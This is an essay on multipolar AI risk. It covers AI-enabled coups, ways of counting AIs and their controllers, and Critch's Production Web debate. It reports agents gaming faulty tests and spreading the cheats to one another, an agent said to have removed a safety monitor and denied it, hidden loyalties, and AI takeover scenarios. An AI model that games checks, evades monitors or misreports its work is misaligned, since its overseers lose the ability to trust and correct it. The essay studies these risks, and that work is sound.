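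A determined leader could also abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some, such as terms in a contract with an AI company, would be hard for a leader to remove alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Leaders who don't know who will be able to seize power also have a reason to support limits on everyone, though this reason is weakest for a leader who already expects to win.

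### Rival firms and rival states

A coup by one group may still be possible when several companies and countries have powerful AI, though rival companies make it harder. Davidson told AXRP that even two independent developers would provide much of this protection, because each could inspect the other's AIs. One company's AI might control a robot while the other's could shut it down.

But owning a good AI doesn't give a company command of the state's weapons. If a president had already put loyal AIs in charge of the army's robots, a rival firm could advise the opposition but couldn't install its software in the robots. Foreign rivals may have even less influence inside the country. They could stop a new dictator from ruling the world and still leave the dictator in charge at home. A coup can therefore succeed in a world that stays multipolar in Bostrom's sense.

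Rivals might also fall behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose a country's output is 1 divided by the number of years it has left before some date, and country A is a year ahead of country B. When A has ten years left and B has eleven, A produces 10 percent more. When A has one year left and B has two, A produces twice as much, and when A has a tenth of a year left, it produces eleven times as much. With exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. A's lead might not grow this large in practice, because no real economy could follow this curve to the end and B could catch up by copying A.

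Davidson argued that the number of people in control in the United States also affects other countries. Without a coup, American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would lower its price, and many powerful Americans would oppose dominating their allies. A dictator could order every company to charge foreigners as much as possible.

### Would the AIs refuse?

Developers could train AIs to refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers sometimes have. Anthropic adopts this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation and asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands". Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and it should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if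 Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, remain accountable, and are acting openly.

If Anthropic engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, without deception or sabotage. This would deny the plotters Claude's labour, which matters a great deal if they have no other AIs. It would do less against plotters who have other AIs and only need Claude to stand aside, as Davidson's idle 90 percent do. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialised one, and a military system could well be specialised.

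A rule against helping with coups is also difficult to write. In a constitutional crisis, courts, legislators and the president may disagree about what is legal. Forethought worries that a leader with exclusive access to good AI could search for a legal argument that other AIs would accept. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that an AI might follow its best prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted in good faith.

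Filan worried instead that AIs might follow the law too well. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, and Davidson agreed that an army of law-abiding AIs could make good changes of this kind impossible. The outcome of such a crisis is partly open with a human army, but whoever trains an AI army has to settle in advance what it will do, perhaps without realising it.

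Companies may also keep versions of their models that will follow any instruction, for testing. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* asked why anyone needed to build them. Someone conceded in reply that companies could probably do without them, and could instead adapt a model for a particular test and then delete it. Another commenter distrusted the alternative, an AI that acts on its own values, because people couldn't correct it if those values turned out to be terrible. A refusal that no human can override protects against a bad controller but also limits what good controllers can do.

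Plotters might also hesitate because they don't trust their AI. Filan argued that a company able to give an AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI had secret aims of its own. Even executives who were 95 percent confident in their AI would be taking a 5 percent chance of handing it the country, and they already have comfortable lives. Davidson replied that a company willing to deploy the AI widely would have accepted most of this risk already. He conceded that plotters would probably need to deploy their AI in the army faster than they otherwise would, so fear of misalignment could hold some of them back.

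### When preventing one takeover affects the other

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He gave roughly the same chance for AI takeover. Many safeguards should reduce both risks, including audits, whistleblower protection and monitoring of how companies use their computers. The main conflict is over merging AI development into one project, which could ease the race between companies but would give more power to fewer people.

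One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that preventing human takeovers might be harmful. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover only a tenth of it, and that whichever happens first rules out the other. Raising the chance of a human takeover by one percentage point then lowers expected value by 0.1 points. It also makes the other possible futures one point less likely in total, and if a share *p* of those would have ended in AI takeover, this adds back *p* points. Expected value therefore rises overall whenever *p* is above 10 percent, and Davidson's own guess for *p* is about 10 percent.

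The weak point is assuming that a human takeover reduces the chances of AI takeover and of a good outcome in equal proportion. One reply pointed out that people attempting a coup have to trust their AIs with enormous power and can't use many humans to supervise them, since most humans would oppose the plan. If the AIs were misaligned, they would probably take over then. Human takeovers would therefore succeed mostly where the AIs were obedient and AI takeover was already unlikely, so they would mainly replace good outcomes. This is a strong objection to treating a coup as insurance against AI takeover. It doesn't show that every safeguard against coups is harmless, and another reply recommended judging them one at a time.

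It may also be hard to tell which kind of takeover has occurred. A commenter noted that misaligned AIs might leave a human leader in place for a while because doing so was useful in international politics. Everyone, including the leader, would think the leader controlled the AIs when no human did.

The assumption that human rule would be ten times better is also questionable. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, though the note is rough and he invited others to criticise it. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AIs for being kind and honest. People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI probably wouldn't be.

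There are also good arguments that AI takeover would be worse. If an AI takes over, its training has failed in at least one important way. People mostly value happiness, friendship and love, whereas an AI's values could be much stranger. Davidson also acknowledges that developers increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward getting things done, so the good behavior of early-2025 chatbots is a poor guide to later systems. An AI with a strong drive to finish projects might waste most of the future without being cruel. A commenter on the forum version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that several people there had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

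Neither side has evidence from a person or an AI that has ruled the world, and the answer depends heavily on which human and which AI are being compared. Davidson suggests that a dictator might become gentler once secure, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that rulers with an AI advantage would probably use it to entrench themselves. A single human in control is therefore a poor guarantee of a good outcome.

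### A million AIs under one office or thousands of owners

Two countries could each have a million equally capable AIs. A single office could command all the AIs in one country, while 5,000 people and companies own 200 each in the other.

| Protection | One office | 5,000 owners | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and balances | nobody else has comparable AIs | other owners can resist | number of independent controllers |
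| Human refusal | only the office's few staff can refuse | each owner can refuse | number of people whose help a plotter needs |
| Exposure | few people know the plan | a plot among many owners is likely to leak | number of people who know |
| Refusal by AIs | depends on their training | depends on their training | what the AIs will refuse, and how many separately trained kinds there are |
| AIs monitoring each other | the office can ignore the warning | owners can act on it | separately trained AIs and independent controllers |

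Suppose that, as in Davidson's example, a plotter needs a tenth of the AIs and the rest will do nothing. The office can give the order itself. In the other country, the plotter needs the help of 500 owners to get 100,000 AIs. If each owner independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. Both countries have the same number of AIs, so the difference is due entirely to how many people control them.

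Adding more AIs would not protect the first country in the same way, because copies with the same training are likely to accept or refuse an order together. Ten separately trained kinds of AI would be safer than one, as long as the office hadn't chosen all of them for their obedience.

The advantage of having 5,000 owners depends on how evenly the AIs are divided among them and on who developed the AIs. If one company owned a tenth of the total, it could act alone. If all the owners bought from one developer that had given its AIs a hidden loyalty, the developer might control all one million AIs. The landlords who used RealPage's pricing software were in a milder version of this position.

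Five thousand owners may also be a small part of the population. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that replacing human labour can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. If the owners no longer needed workers, everyone else would lose the ability to strike or refuse, even if no owner had plotted against them. The owners could still keep each other in check, but they might have little reason to protect anybody else.

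## One model with a billion users: how many AIs and how many controllers

Placing a system on the 2020 grid requires counting its AIs and its humans. For ChatGPT, an assistant made by OpenAI, both numbers depend heavily on the counting rule. ChatGPT is part of a service that had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

### Four ways to count the AIs

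Training a language model fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. A company can load the same weights onto thousands of machines, so one could count each set of weights as one AI. Even by this rule, ChatGPT is several AIs. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements, shows that at least five models were available in ChatGPT and its work and coding tools in late October 2026: GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna.

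Users don't always choose which model answers them. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on a larger model, and left it out of the model menu. In October, it made GPT-6's answers shorter and less flattering on the Free and Go plans, but didn't change the main GPT-6 on the Plus and Pro plans. Two versions then ran under the name GPT-6, and an outsider can't tell from the name whether they had different weights or only different instructions.

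Reid and colleagues count every running copy as an AI, which gives a far larger number. If the average user spends ten minutes a week in conversation, 1.2 billion users would have about 1.2 million conversations going on at a typical moment, each with its own context (the text and files the model can draw on when it answers). One machine can handle many conversations at once, so counting machines would give another number.

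Operational separation depends on how much the running copies communicate. Two strangers' conversations normally exchange nothing, so they are separate systems even if the same machine handles both. A memory feature that carries facts between one person's conversations connects them loosely, and a team of coding agents that edit the same files all day might be a single system. Separation also depends on the time period considered, because this month's conversations can affect each other months later if a company trains its next model on them.

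Hoffman counts agents by shared goals. By that measure, copies of one model can be separate agents, because companies train them to help whoever is using them. If a landlord and a tenant each ask a copy to negotiate the rent, both copies follow the same principle, "help my user", but work towards opposite results. The copies share a goal only where training has given them an aim that doesn't depend on the user. Refusing to help anyone build a bomb is one such aim, and a hidden loyalty to the developer would be another.

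### Three ways to count the humans

By Critch and Krueger's rule, OpenAI counts as one stakeholder only while it is united. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of employees have contributed text to the rules for its models' behaviour, anyone on the staff can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. If those people seriously disagreed over an important change, OpenAI would count as more than one stakeholder.

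Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products in September 2026. This probably includes firms that only buy subscriptions for their staff, so fewer than 2.5 million build their own products on the models. The users are the third and largest group, and they overlap with the other two.

The same service can therefore land in any cell of the grid:

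| What someone wants to know | Humans | AIs | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can retrain or withdraw GPT-6? | OpenAI | one set of weights | single/single |
| Whose wishes does GPT-6 have to serve? | all its users | one set of weights | multi/single |
| How much work can OpenAI direct? | OpenAI | every running copy | single/multi |
| Could users' agents get in each other's way? | all the users involved | every separate agent | multi/multi |

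Sometimes even the model can't tell how many principals it has. Many businesses use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their own software send requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) notes that a model used this way can't know whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. A request to rewrite a letter might come from a programmer testing an app or from one of the app's million customers.

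### How companies rank the principals

A shoe shop might tell its chatbot to discuss only shoes, and a customer might then ask it for help with chemistry homework. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, settles such conflicts by giving every instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels in the 2025 version are:

1. **Root.** These rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Most are prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks.
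2. **System.** OpenAI can vary these rules with the product or with the user's age.
3. **Developer.** A business that builds on the model gives these instructions.
4. **User.** The person in the conversation gives these.
5. **Guideline.** The model can drop these defaults on a hint. Someone who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear.

Text that the model finds in web pages, files or the output of other programs has no authority unless someone higher up grants it. The shop's chatbot should therefore keep answering only questions about shoes, even if a web page contains instructions to help with chemistry.

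In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most rules are defaults that developers and users can change, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

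The new version also requires the model to support attempts to correct it or shut it down. It adds a ban on delegating forbidden tasks, which matters more as AIs multiply, because a limit on one agent does little if that agent can pass the task to another.

OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them, whereas the machine in Critch and Russell's theorem adds up its principals' interests. A root rule overrides the wishes of a billion users, and a shop's instruction overrides a customer's, however much the customer cares.

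OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business to competitors. That may hold for restrictions users notice, but users often can't see a developer's instructions, and developers may not know about instructions OpenAI has inserted. Both may therefore be subject to control they don't know about.

Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for Claude, and uses it in training. The January 2026 version names three kinds of principal, whom Claude should generally trust in this order: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Users keep some protections that an operator can't remove. Anthropic also credits several Claude models with helping to write the document, so AIs had a small part in drafting the rules about whose instructions they should give more weight.

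These documents describe what the companies intend, but OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the update that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### What a user can stop

Users instruct the model, but they can't retrain it or withdraw it. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT, though developers could still use them through the API at the time. Users can complain or leave. OpenAI also invites public feedback on the Spec and has changed it in response, but the company decides which changes to make.

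ChatGPT therefore has a great many principals but very few controllers. It has at least one controller, OpenAI. A government or court with authority over the company could also order it to withdraw a model, and so might count as another.

This conclusion assumes that "the AI" means the weights. If it means one conversation, each user is a controller too, since anyone can end their own conversation or restart it with different instructions. The number of controllers therefore depends on what counts as an AI, which is a problem for the grid. Someone who counts weights as AIs but users as controllers is mixing the two definitions, and may conclude that a billion people jointly control GPT-6 when each controls only their own use of it.

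Anyone can download an open-weight model and control their own copy. A company that downloads Llama-3.1-8B can retrain its copy, switch it off or keep using it for as long as it likes. One set of weights therefore has thousands of controllers, and none of them can recall the copies that others hold.

### Acting alike without communicating

Whether many copies should count as one AI depends partly on whether they behave alike. Shared training can make copies behave similarly without contact between them, and even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer co-written by Reid, describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each question had four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match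 only a third of the time.

Some of this agreement may not come from training, since people with very different educations can also fall for the same tempting wrong answer. But the correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted even between models with different suppliers or designs.

Suppose a reviewer misses one in ten dangerous flaws in bridge designs. Three independent reviewers would all miss the same flaw one time in a thousand, but three with identical blind spots would all miss it one time in ten. Three related AIs would fall somewhere in between. If all three approved a design, an engineer couldn't tell from their agreement whether the design was sound or they had all missed a flaw.

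Counting sets of weights can therefore overstate the number of independent judgements. The same problem arises when one model grades another's work, because the grader may share the error it is supposed to find.

### Learning to cheat from a neighbour

AIs can also become more alike by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each before running it. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty and would fail any correct program. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code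 that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its copies worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions from the previous round, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record held only honest work.

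Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and left the other 191 to act for themselves. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of those with none. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share ended at 12 percent.

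The network figures have weaknesses as evidence that cheating neighbours cause agents to cheat. Vaid didn't randomly assign agents to have cheating neighbours, and cheating spread on only one of the two programming problems. On the other, every agent followed the rule. The experiments that showed agents identical code and changed only the label are more convincing. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent with the addition of one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

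That 68 percent is also a reason to be cautious about relying on inspection, because a rejected program still shows other agents how to pass the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, also cheated.

The ranking of principals does little to prevent this. The record was a file that agents opened with a tool, and under OpenAI's rules, instructions in text from a tool have no authority. But the agents copied an example in the file without being ordered to. The team's instructions did include a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and some agents may have read it as permission. When Vaid removed that sentence, the number who copied fell only from 81 to 68 out of 84.

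Vaid's total of 20,111 agents is an example of the counting problem. The total includes each session of a model that submitted work, counted once per round. Twelve networks of 191 live agents contain 2,292 agents, but they add 9,167 to the total because there were four rounds and one session is missing. Counting by weights instead gives a total of six models.

### Likeness, influence and coordination

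Many copies of a model might do the same thing because they share training, share instructions or influence each other, and these causes call for different remedies. An investigator can start by cutting the connections between the copies. If they still act alike, the likely reason is shared training or shared instructions, and connecting them to different models might help. If they stop acting alike, they had been influencing each other, and changing what each can see might be enough. Vaid's warnings worked this way. When one cheater appeared in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

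For influence to count as deliberate coordination, the agents would have to act on a common plan, perhaps by dividing up the work or holding back until others were ready. Vaid's results can be explained without such a plan. Each agent worked on a private copy of its task, and a message from the cheater recommending the cheat made almost no difference. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, and without it, 54 of 84 did.

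Gradient Institute has described agents at leading AI companies that were each meant to work alone but found each other and began working together without explicit instruction. Two copies of a model might also coordinate without exchanging messages. If they could recognise each other as copies, each might predict what the other would do and settle on the same plan, so cutting the connections between them to test for coordination wouldn't always reveal it.

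### Are copies really the same agent?

One objection to treating copies as one AI is that small differences can matter a lot. Humans share almost all their genes and learn in broadly similar ways, yet they fight wars over values. Slightly different training data or a different random starting point might likewise give two models different aims.

This is a good argument about separately trained models, and Vaid's results support it. An accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times. Which models are more easily influenced may depend on the task, though. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

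Copies with the same weights can differ only through chance and context. Context clearly matters, since Vaid's agents cheated more often in some conditions than in others, but its effect may not last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70 percent of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the difference disappeared with the conversation. AIs with long memories could become more distinct from each other, and counting AIs by their weights would then be a poorer guide to how they behave.

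A deeper objection is that what counts as one actor depends on the level of description. Historians treat the United States as a single actor when they write about the nuclear arms race, and as hundreds of millions of people when they write about its elections. Even one person can be torn between conflicting impulses. A thousand AIs with different aims could count as one actor if they all accepted a common government, and a single AI could count as several if its parts worked against each other.

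One option is to count two agents wherever serious conflict between them is a real possibility. This is useful because fear of conflict is one of the main reasons people care whether a world is multipolar. But it makes some arguments circular. If someone says a world contains only one agent because they expect peace, they can't then argue that it will be peaceful because it contains only one agent. An engineer can count weights and connections before knowing how the AIs will behave, so those counts avoid the circularity and can serve as evidence about whether conflict is likely.

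### Matching the count to the risk

For a flaw that comes from training, such as a blind spot or a hidden loyalty, the best starting count of AIs is the number of sets of weights, though this may be too high if the models are related. A hospital that checks prescriptions with three copies of one model has little more than one check on that model's blind spots. To judge whether bad habits could spread, the hospital needs to know which agents can read each other's work. The number of running copies is the right count for estimating how much labour a small group could command, as in Forethought's coup scenario. The risk of collusion or war between AIs depends most on what each one is trying to achieve and for whom.

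The number of users shows how many people's wishes may clash and how many could suffer from a mistake. The number of businesses matters because each one can give the model instructions that its customers never see. The number of controllers matters for abuse and repair. When OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering in October, one company's decision changed the answers on every Free and Go account, and a harmful change could have reached the same people just as quickly. Repairing a downloadable model would require each of its owners to install the new version.

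## Many companies, each with its own AI: the Production Web

Suppose thousands of companies each run their own AI, and each AI is aligned with its company, meaning that it tries to do what the company wants regardless of the effect on anyone else. This is multi/multi delegation, which the multiplicity thesis gives some reason to expect. If this kind of alignment is enough to prevent a catastrophe, researchers can concentrate on one human and one AI and largely ignore how many there are of each. If it isn't, the 2020 grid changes what they should work on.

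Critch argued in 2021 that it isn't enough. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is mainly responsible. The best known is the Production Web, a fuller version of the machine economy that he and Krueger sketched the year before.

### From management software to extinction

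The first version of the story goes as follows:

1. Several firms sell a "management assistant", software that studies a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes among staff.
2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and increasingly trade with each other. Some supply materials, construction and electricity, and others have robots that can build almost anything. Together they can operate without any input from outside, and Critch calls them the production web.
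4. One of them develops a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap. The companies abandon banks for faster digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Nobody can win an antitrust case, because the law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
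6. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, they depend on them for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended factories. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends in human extinction. In a second version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand regular reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries give in or lose importance. In the fourth, which is much faster, trading programs that run on a digital currency have deals with almost every large company within 150 days. They win people over with free houses and food, then cover the land with factories that build more factories.

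The versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step and recovers when somebody interferes. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to drop out.

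Competition keeps the Production Web going. If one company slows down, its customers go to a faster one, so correcting or shutting down a single AI changes very little. Critch therefore distinguishes two kinds of remedy. Developers could give every AI a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and governments and industries could reduce the pressure to produce. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

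Another of his stories, Flash War, shows why changing who makes a decision may not help. Two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks and automatically retaliate with everything they have, until a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the false alarm has the same result because they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

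The grid is useful here because the pressure in the Production Web comes from rival owners. If a single government owned all the companies, it could run as many AIs without worrying about losing customers to faster competitors. It might still race against other governments, and it would have the power over its citizens that makes coups dangerous. But competition between the companies would no longer force it to give up control, so this cause of the disaster depends more on the number of independent principals than on the number of AIs.

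One admirer of the post, who assigned it to everyone they mentored, still doubted that the economy would always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may rebel. The story requires strong competition almost everywhere for a long time.

### The automated chief executive

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, asked in the comments why a company aligned with its shareholders would do any of this. He accepted that aligned firms would automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of what they earned, but argued that this describes how they make money, not what they do with it. The shareholders would still own the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned firm ought to put as much effort into securing them as it had into building factories.

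Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive. At first, the AI meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it when its decisions depart from what the members want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage with fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will become less faithful to the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never manage to agree to stop. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle to such an agreement.

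Christiano thought this AI was simply misaligned. In his view, alignment research exists to prevent AIs that keep their owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want, as well as AIs that behave well only when somebody can check.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about the word "aligned". Critch used it as a matter of degree, and thought Christiano used it as a condition that an AI either meets or doesn't. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees but still considered the automated chief executive clearly misaligned. The rest of the disagreement depends on what the AI tells its board.

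Suppose two rival companies would each earn 10 if both kept the meetings and 6 if both dropped them, because unsupervised AIs make expensive mistakes. If only one drops them, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. Each board does better by dropping the meetings, whatever its rival does. A perfectly honest and loyal AI might recommend this while explaining that both companies will probably end up with 6 instead of 10. Christiano's objection doesn't rule out this version of the story, because the AI hides nothing and the board gets the best result it can reach alone. But the AI would also point out that a deal with the rival would earn each company 4 more, so anyone telling this story has to explain why the companies don't make one.

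Christiano also doubted that companies would lose much ground to competitors by looking after people. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99 percent of their income, while you reinvest 95 percent and spend the rest on human needs. He estimated that your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the fall is nearer a third, which makes his case a little stronger. Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost a rich economy very little, and taxes already move far more than this from those who save a lot to those who save little.

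Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny, but he worried about the early years, when a group that cared only about power might quickly get ahead. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a faction starts to put efficiency first, too subtly for the countries' leaders to meet and regulate it. That country grows faster, and the other lets a similar faction develop in order to keep up. Eventually the two factions cooperate better than the countries do.

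Christiano couldn't see why they would. An American manufacturer that gives its methods to a Chinese competitor does worse than one that sells them, so competition should eliminate companies that give their methods away. Critch replied that two companies could still charge each other less when this benefited both. But that is ordinary trade, which doesn't require companies to value production for its own sake. Cooperation is the least convincing step in the story, because the companies have to compete hard enough to displace people and also cooperate well enough to overpower them.

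Carl Shulman objected that governments would intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown. They already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that everyone was about to die, including the leaders themselves. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment between each AI and its user would remove most of the risk. He conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous gambles, but thought this unlikely.

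Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance this century that two or more cultures would loosen their control over technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3 percent chance of a "unipolar" world takeover.

Rohin Shah, who drafted a newsletter summary of Critch's post, thought that the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people greatly reduced either one. Critch agreed, so his position was milder than the post might suggest. He thought that good enough alignment would help a great deal, but that companies already had strong reasons to work on it, and that an additional researcher would do more good by studying how rival owners and their AIs could reach agreements.

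### Could the AIs arrange the deal?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, suggested that aligned AIs could do this research themselves. If each AI does what its user wants, its user can ask it to design an AI that cooperates better. Even an uncooperative AI would have reason to make itself cooperative if it thought the others might do the same. Kosoy considered it plausible that this would reduce the problem to aligning one AI with one user.

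In the example of the two boards, the AIs would need a way to check that neither company had secretly dropped its meetings. They might be much better at this than lawyers, for instance if each could inspect the other's code. But they would have to act before either company got too far ahead to want a deal.

Another commenter described how this could go wrong. Two countries rely on AIs that are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. Each AI advises its leaders to make an automatic threat, believing this is the safest policy. The threats set off a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would give so much control to such incompetent AIs, and expected more competent ones to forecast the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might trust an AI with war because it had done well at other things.

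Kosoy had set out a broader framework in a comment on a November 2020 post by Critch. It tracks progress in what AIs can do, in aligning one AI with one user ("atomic" alignment), and in aligning all AIs together with society ("social" alignment).

| What keeps up with AI capability | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither kind of alignment | AIs serve nobody, and the future contains almost nothing of value |
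| Only alignment with single users | a small minority takes all the power, or factions go to war |
| Both kinds | the future is good for everyone |

The Production Web doesn't fit neatly into any row. The AIs begin by serving their users, as in the second row, but nobody ends up with what they wanted, not even the shareholders. Christiano suspected that Critch was more worried about futures that nobody wants than about rule by a minority. The distinction matters because a minority that gains from the outcome will defend it, whereas if everyone loses, everyone has a reason to make a deal.

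Kosoy also thought the right kind of research depended on how many powerful AIs there would be. If one system ends up with all the power, it needs either a democratic design or very secure rules about who can use it. With a moderate number, the AIs must be good at coordinating, and that skill may or may not come automatically with greater ability. If there are as many powerful AIs as people, companies and governments could still use their wealth to get most of the benefit, and Kosoy thought only regulation might prevent this.

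### Would better alignment only bring release forward?

In his 2020 post, Critch had made a more provocative claim, that research on aligning AIs with their users generally does little to protect humanity's existence. Much of his case rested on the idea that companies wait to release a product until it is reliable enough. On this view, if the required reliability score is 90, better research helps a company reach 90 sooner, but the product it releases still scores 90.

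Christiano thought companies trade reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150. Without research that improves reliability, it might release a product with a reliability of 70 and a speed of 80. If research raised reliability to 90, the company would release a safer product with a speed of 60.

Christiano pointed out that the Production Web fits his model better than Critch's, because the boards in the story accept less faithful AIs in exchange for speed. Critch answered that the required standard would be low, because companies would ask whether an AI was reliable enough to give them an advantage, and few would ask whether it was safe for a world full of similar AIs. This worry is reasonable, but it is a reason to raise the standard, and a higher standard is easier to meet when the research is further along.

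### A million nearly reliable AIs

In the 2021 exchange, Critch warned against treating numbers very close to 1 as if they were exactly 1. One multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 in 10^44, which is practically zero. He meant this as a warning about rounding. Read as a forecast for a million AIs, each with a 99.99 percent chance of never failing, it assumes that they fail independently and that any single failure is fatal. Changing either assumption transforms the result:

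| Assumption | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|
| AIs fail independently, and any failure is fatal | about 4 in 10^44 |
| AIs fail independently, and each failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal | about 99 percent |
| All the AIs fail together or not at all, and failure is fatal | 99.99 percent |

In the first two cases, we should expect about a hundred failures. Whether people survive them depends on how well everyone else, including the other 999,900 AIs, can contain the damage. The third case could apply to a million copies of one model. The high figure is a little misleading, because if the copies failed, no working AIs would be left to help. We can therefore infer very little about the danger from the number of AIs unless we also know how similar they are and how much harm one can do.

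The sum also doesn't describe the Production Web very well. Each company in the story drifts slightly, and the drift adds up because they all move in the same direction, without any one company making a fatal mistake.

### Experiments with agents that have to get along

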